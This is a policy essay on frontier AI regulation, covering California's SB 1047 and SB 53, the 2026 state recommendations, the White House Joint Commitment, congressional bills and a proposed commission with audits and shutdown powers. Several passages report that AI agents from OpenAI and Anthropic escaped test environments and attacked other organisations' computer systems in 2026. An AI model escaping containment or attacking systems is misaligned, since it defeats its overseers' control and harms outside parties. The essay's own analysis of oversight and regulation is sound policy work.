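It is easy to fit explanations to known results, so a fairer test is whether they predict new ones. If police consent matters as much as the facial recognition cases suggest, a Massachusetts bill filed in January 2027 with police chiefs' support should move faster than its predecessors, and another bill copying the commission's report should stall again.

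## Frontier AI: what has been tried and what a commission would have to overcome

Nobody has put the opposing sides of frontier AI policy on one commission and asked them to write a text together. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, which a handful of companies make. California has twice asked experts how to regulate these companies, and the White House has made a voluntary agreement with their leaders. In Congress, the three main bills would each create a regulator, but none has passed.

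### California's veto, report and law

In 2024 California legislators passed Senate Bill 1047, an attempt to prevent catastrophes caused by very large AI models. According to the California Legislature, the bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required them to be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and give the attorney general access to their safety documents. Local News Matters (2025) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that it would curtail innovation, and formed a working group on the subject at the same time.

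The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Their co-writers and reviewers came almost entirely from universities and research institutes. They were experts, not representatives of opposing sides, so none could make a concession on behalf of a company or consumer group. But the group was not detached from the dispute, since Li had publicly criticised SB 1047 and founded an AI company.

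*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out the group's conclusions in June 2025 and took no position on any particular bill. Under its "trust but verify" approach, developers disclose how they manage risks and outsiders check. The group favoured legal protection for whistleblowers and independent evaluators, a system for reporting harmful incidents, and thresholds that the state could revise as the technology changed. When the Governor of California (2025) released the report, Congress was considering whether to override state AI laws.

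Newsom signed a new bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, a year after his veto. The advocacy groups Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action had sponsored it, according to a July committee analysis by the California Legislature (2025). The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and bars them from punishing employees who raise safety concerns. The Department of Technology must also recommend updates every year, based partly on "multistakeholder input", according to the Governor of California's (2025) signing announcement.

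SB 53 followed the working group closely on disclosure but only loosely on verification. It does not require outside audits. The July version of the bill protected both employees and contractors who report risks, but the final version protects only employees. A September analysis by the California Legislature (2025) acknowledges that the bill changed to address opponents' concerns, and Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The law as published by the California Legislature also prevents the public from obtaining incident reports through records requests.

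The working group gave legislators a respectable set of principles, but it could not settle the argument with industry because industry was not part of the group. That argument took place later in the legislature, where the companies got their way on several points.

### A return to the vetoed ideas

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations' computer systems. On 18 September Newsom ordered the Government Operations Agency and the Office of Emergency Services to propose changes to state law by 16 November. Kuang (2026) pointed out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom was reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, including the "kill switch" for shutting down a dangerous model.

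*Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) named four advisers. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University had reviewed a draft of the 2025 report, Alondra Nelson and Jason Goldman had worked in the White House, and Rob Reich of Stanford had advised the federal AI safety institute. As in 2024, no seat went to a company, a union or a consumer group. Residents could join a separate online deliberation about AI's effects, which the Governor of California (2026) had described in May as "a seat at the table". The deliberation gives officials a sense of public opinion, but participants cannot bargain over a rule.

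The Government Operations Agency wrote the recommendations after consulting the four experts and the emergency office, and Newsom released them on 18 November. The table compares them with the earlier texts.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Recommendations, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year | Not required | Required during training, development and use, by licensed auditors |
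| Shutting down a model | Developer must be able to | No duty | Developer must show it can, and the state can order it in an emergency |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Report within 48 hours, and report more kinds of incident |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Employees protected | Contractors and former employees protected too |
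| AI that designs new AI | No specific rule | Developers report risks from their internal use of models | State can cap it |

The recommendations are stricter than the vetoed bill in several respects. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would also set baseline standards, which SB 53 leaves to the companies. Newsom signed two laws in September that prepare for this. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

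Safety groups were enthusiastic. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) quotes the Secure AI Project, which had sponsored SB 53, and several others. But the article draws on the governor's office, so it doesn't show how strong the opposition is. Opposition is more likely to come from investors and start-up founders. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) reports that many of them welcomed the White House's hands-off policy at a San Francisco technology event in October.

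Anthropic said it was encouraged that the recommendations advanced the discussion of independent evaluation, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Cuéllar, who led the 2025 working group before becoming Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, spoke for the company.

Legislators quickly introduced a package on 7 December that would temporarily ban self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a bill by Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker that would limit the share of computing power the five fastest-moving laboratories can spend on AI that improves itself. The emergency office would adjust the limit every quarter.

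### Washington's promise, task force and bills

On 29 September 2026 President Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised internal controls on their models, independent evaluations, and a board-level committee to review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, nobody announced a way to enforce it.

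Londono (2026) wrote for the libertarian Cato Institute, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, that the agreement was in many ways a positive step but left questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies could reduce the risks. Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, had made a similar case earlier that month in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*.

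In early October the White House launched the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expects Clayton to let the six companies form a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own members. As chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, Clayton oversaw one such body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices stockbrokers.

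FINRA has thousands of members, and its board includes public-interest directors. Six AI companies could protect one another much more easily, and Nguyen warns that nobody will trust them to define safety alone. He would add members from banks and hospitals that use AI, government laboratories and public-interest groups. If the companies rejected their advice, these members could object in public or complain to a government overseer. His proposal comes closer to a commission of opponents than anything Washington has set up, though the added members would only advise.

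| Process | Who took part | Who had no seat | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| California working group, 2024–25 | Academics and researchers | Companies, unions, consumer groups | Principles that SB 53 partly adopted |
| California advisers, 2026 | Four policy experts and two state agencies | Companies, unions, consumer groups | Recommendations, then bills in December |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | The president and six companies | Smaller developers, unions, safety and consumer groups | Voluntary promises |
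| Super Intelligence Force, since October 2026 | Federal officials, working with the six companies | Public-interest groups, businesses that use AI, allied governments | A date for hiring auditors |

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Companies that miss the deadline don't face a fine, but they risk displeasing the president.

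They also compare the three main bills in Congress. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- The *FRONTIER Act*, in a version revised by Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The *MONITOR Act*, by Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would require the government's approval before a company released an advanced model.
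- The *SAFE AI Act*, a draft by two Democrats and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models harm outsiders in unintended ways. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Legislators write AI bills while other stakeholders lobby. Committees had approved 11 by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

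### Proposals for a commission

On 23 October, Zoë Baird, who had advised the commerce secretary on technology under President Biden, asked Congress to create a bipartisan commission and give it six months to produce a first report (*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, 2026). Its members would be the leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, independent experts, and representatives of the public interest and the private sector, including AI developers. The commission would ask what the federal government should do, what developers and deployers must be held responsible for, how they and governments should share information, and which international agreements are most urgent.

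Baird proposes a broader mix of members than any process has had so far, but she does not propose a voting rule or any consequence if the members disagree. She wants Congress to be ready to legislate by spring 2027, though Straus estimates that just setting up a commission can take six months or more.

Her precedents are also weaker than they look. The Aspin-Brown Commission on intelligence after the Cold War scored slightly below the median in Tama's ratings of national security panels. The 9/11 Commission, her other example, scored highest but took 20 months. A private task force at the Markle Foundation, which Baird then led, did produce a blueprint in six months. It started in April 2002 without waiting for Congress, and the 9/11 Commission later used its ideas. Her evidence therefore suggests that a small group should start drafting before Congress creates a commission.

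In 2023 Representatives Ted Lieu, Ken Buck and Anna Eshoo, two Democrats and a Republican, proposed a 20-member congressional commission on AI, split evenly between the two parties' appointees, with an interim report due after six months. Their bill did not become law. A proposed California ballot initiative called for something stronger, a California AI Safety Commission that the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) described as an independent state body with authority to regulate frontier companies.

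The obvious objection to a new commission is delay. Andrew Freedman, who welcomed California's November recommendations, said "the time for navel-gazing is over". He was not replying to Baird, but his argument applies to her plan because experts have examined frontier AI for two years and many of their proposals are ready for a vote. Baird partly agrees. She wants Congress to require embedded reviewers and government safety reviews immediately and leave the rest of the framework to the commission.

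The other objection is capture, meaning that a regulated industry gains control over its regulators. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) quotes Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, making this objection to Anthropic's plan for leading laboratories to agree on safety standards. He objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies". Cohere competes with those companies, so Gomez has an interest in the matter, but he is correct about who would take part.

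Leaving the companies out does not fully prevent capture, because few people understand frontier models and the companies can hire them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie study of how to carry out SB 53, lists 13 authors and five advisers. Since working on it, Cuéllar has joined Anthropic and one of the advisers, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI. Cuéllar's move was legal and ordinary, and it does not suggest that he wrote the 2025 report with a job in mind. Another author has joined California's emergency office, so the state recruits from the same small group. If company seats were openly labelled, the public would at least know whom each member represents.

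### Does anything force a deal?

Several deadlines are near, but few would push both sides to compromise. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. The New York law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The companies already do much of this in California, so they lose little if the date passes without a federal deal. They may worry more about Illinois. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the state will require yearly independent audits from 2028, which no other state had done.

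The new Congress that meets in January is a deadline for Republicans but not for Democrats. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that some Democrats feared Republicans would push through a bill of their choosing before the old Congress ended. Democrats have since won both chambers and can expect better terms by waiting, as reformers did when Section 702 lapsed. Their gains from waiting are limited, because the president can veto a bill and Democrats do not have the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

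This uncertainty could produce a deal later in 2027, as it did in the invented example about hiring software. Companies could then face more state laws and a hostile Congress, while safety advocates could face a veto. But legislators would have to create that pressure with a bill that has a start date, because a general fear of regulation did not produce a code in the UK copyright talks.

### Is anyone willing to act on the advice?

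California's government is more receptive. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature to put incident reporting and shutdown authority into law. His campaign's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a process that "includes industry input but is not captured by it". He has not said whether that means a commission. Newsom may run for president, which gives him a reason to keep the subject prominent after he leaves office.

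A federal commission would need both Congress and the president. Hashim and Irwin reported that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue", so the parties are not completely opposed. But Trump has resisted legislation, and in September he called talk of a slowdown a "conspiracy", according to Kuang. A commission inside the executive branch could suit him better, but he could end it or dismiss its members, as he did at the privacy board.

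The cyberattacks of 2026 should help a commission in either place, as disasters and scandals helped the commissions in Tama's study. But a crisis helps less when the parties see it differently, and these parties disagree at least about the remedy.

### Who the opponents are

AI company leaders now ask for regulation, which makes it harder to identify the opposing sides for a commission. In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published a plan. All three want independent testing before release and a single US-led body to set standards, according to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). They differ over how much power the government should have. Amodei wants an agency that can block a release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

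Opposing stakeholders can easily agree on principles, as the New York task force showed, but their differences appear when they draft the rules. In October *Politico* published a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and arguably worse than current law at stopping a dangerous release. He also feared that passing a weak bill would use up legislators' interest. His newsletter favours strict rules and his is one reading of the draft, but the episode shows why a commission should start by drafting clauses rather than statements of support for safety.

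There are at least four disputes for a commission to settle:

1. *Who decides.* Safety groups want the government to write the standards. Companies accept testing more readily than a state veto over their products.
2. *How fast AI may improve AI.* Amodei proposes a "speed limit", but only as part of an agreement between countries. California's bills would impose one on companies in a single state.
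3. *Who pays for harm.* The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable to outsiders, which costs them more than publishing a framework does.
4. *Who has to comply.* Gomez's objection and the reaction of San Francisco's founders suggest that smaller developers fear rules written for, or by, the giants.

The largest companies and the safety groups could be on the same side of the last dispute, against start-ups. A commission that gave every industry seat to the six signatories of the Joint Commitment would therefore leave out the opposing side. It should also seat companies rather than their trade associations, which took a harder line than their largest members in the federal facial recognition talks.

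### Who can see inside the laboratories

A few firms hold most of the evidence a commission would need, including test results, incident records and details of how they use AI to build AI. In September Anthropic promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. That is far more access than New York's task force got. But until the companies publish firm terms, the access remains "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled", as Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan.

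The evaluators depend on the companies too. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so they can keep working with them. To address this, the November recommendations suggest that state officials might assign auditors to companies instead of letting each company hire its own.

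Employees have also been a source of information, sometimes at personal risk. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI denies that safety concerns played any part in the firings. Outsiders, including a commission without legal powers, cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages.

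Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services already collects incident reports that a commission could use as evidence. The law keeps them from the public, but legislators could let commissioners read them under a duty of confidentiality, much as members of the federal privacy board read classified files.

### What earlier commissions did not face

*Models change faster than commissions report.* Suppose the new Congress created Baird's commission on its first day, 3 January 2027. If appointments took six months and the first report another six, the report would arrive in January 2028. If Congress then passed a law within six months, and it took effect 18 months later, as with most of the SAFE AI Act, the rules would apply from January 2030.

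Even California's quicker process took about 15 months, from Newsom's request for advice in September 2024 to SB 53 taking effect in January 2026. Less than nine months later, Newsom ordered his agencies to strengthen the law. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had "rendered obsolete" a bipartisan House task force's report on AI, which was then 21 months old.

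The usual answer is to write a rule that officials can adjust without new legislation, such as the quarterly caps in the Bonta–Becker bill. This moves much of the dispute from the statute to whoever sets the caps each quarter. A standing commission would be more useful there than one that writes a single report, because its members could revise limits they had already argued over. Texas's forensic science commission has adapted to new methods this way for two decades, although DNA analysis never changed as quickly as frontier AI does.

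*Talks among competitors can look like collusion.* On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the merged company that includes xAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). If rivals agree to release fewer or weaker products, customers may pay more for less, whatever the motive. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to hold safety talks. Altman has said safety work need not wait for one.

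US courts generally protect competitors who jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would help them, but not competitors who privately agree to slow down. This gives a commission an advantage over talks between companies, because its job is to advise a legislature, and a public official can attend every session. The protection is incomplete because companies could still exchange business secrets outside the sessions. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance on what members may discuss would probably be enough for a commission.

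Congress could override a state deal. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 aimed to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December, none of the three main federal bills would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called a remarkable shift. Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", in the words of Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

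The threat of federal preemption weakens any state commission. A company has less reason to make concessions in California if it expects the federal government to override the result, and Colorado's negotiators faced a similar threat. But preemption is also what companies most want from Congress, so safety groups could agree to a single national rule in exchange for making it strict. Neither side can make that trade in a state commission, so the commission would have to write a text good enough for Congress to copy.

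*Other countries are absent.* An American deal would not bind Chinese developers, and companies can cite them as a reason to refuse strict limits. Baird wants agreements with China, and Amodei has ranked possible ones from easiest (a ban on uses such as making biological weapons) to hardest (a general pause). Nguyen would give allies such as Britain's AI Security Institute a forum in the new self-regulatory body. A US commission can do little about other countries' absence except avoid rules that make sense only if every country follows them. Shutdown tests and incident reports make sense even if only one country requires them, because they make a company safer whatever its rivals do. A tight cap on AI research is harder to justify if only the United States adopts it.

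### A design that fits the record

California is the best place to start, since it has a willing governor-elect, a legislature that is already working on bills, and many of the companies. It should legislate first. The audits, shutdown tests and 48-hour incident reports in the November recommendations are specific enough to enact without another round of advice. A commission would then take over the harder work of keeping those rules up to date. It could have these features:

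1. *Eleven seats.* Four go to developers, including at least one small company, and four to safety, consumer, civil rights and labour groups. Each camp's organisations choose their own delegates. Three go to scientists who take no money from developers.
2. *Eight votes to adopt a text.* One camp and all the scientists together have seven, so every text needs at least one opponent.
3. *A permanent statute and a necessary job.* The three scientists would license auditors and assign them to companies. Developers could not sell or train large models without a current audit, much as Texas laboratories cannot do court work without accreditation.
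4. *Access.* Members could read audits and incident reports in confidence. They could compel other records if one member from each camp agreed, a safeguard modelled on the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's.
5. *Private bargaining and public votes.* The statute would need an exception to California's open-meeting law for small drafting groups. A state lawyer would attend to stop any talk of prices or release dates.
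6. *One narrow question every six months.* The first might be how much computing power a company can spend on AI that improves itself.
7. *An uncertain no-deal outcome.* If eight members could not agree, each camp would submit a final text, and the scientists would have to choose one without editing it. The legislature would then vote on that text, or on an agreed one, within 60 days and without amendments.

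None of the twelve bodies used the last feature, so it needs the most explanation. American baseball teams and players settle salary disputes in a similar way. An extreme text is likely to lose, so each side has a reason to moderate its own, and neither can be sure of winning. Both sides in the hiring-software example preferred a compromise under this kind of uncertainty. The feature also removes the advantage of waiting, which did so much damage in the facial recognition talks.

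Other parts have better evidence. The Texas commission's control over licences and accreditation helped it last, and Colorado's second group agreed on a text after bargaining in private. Congress used votes without amendments for military base closures. Nobody has tried the combination, though, and a future legislature could repeal any of it, including the legislature's promise to vote.

### The strongest case against it

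The best argument against this commission is that California does not need the companies' consent. Maryland's legislators needed police support because a bill that police opposed would probably have stalled again. In California, the governor-elect wants a law, and the attorney general has backed a bill and sued OpenAI over its agents' attack. Expert advisers have written recommendations without industry members. If a majority is ready to act, giving industry four seats would only give the companies another chance to weaken a law they could not block.

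California's history supports this view. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required audits and a working shutdown system. Within a year, study and lobbying had produced a milder law, but the attacks of 2026 then led Newsom to ask for audits and shutdown powers. The search for consensus delayed California by about two years, during which the companies built much stronger models.

Frontier AI could also cause a different kind of harm from those earlier commissions dealt with, which changes the earlier comparison of weak and strict rules. A state can correct a weak rule on hiring software after a few years of complaints, but it might have no chance to correct a weak rule on frontier models after a catastrophe. Even a small chance of getting a strict rule could therefore be worth more than the certainty of a weak one.

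Legislating first answers much of this argument, because the commission could not delay rules already in force, but it does not answer all of it. Within a month after a strict law was signed in Colorado, officials promised to soften it, and it never took effect. Developers would have reason to expect the same if the bill enacting California's new rules also created a commission to revise them. Legislators could reduce that risk by filling the commission's seats only after companies had completed one full round of audits.
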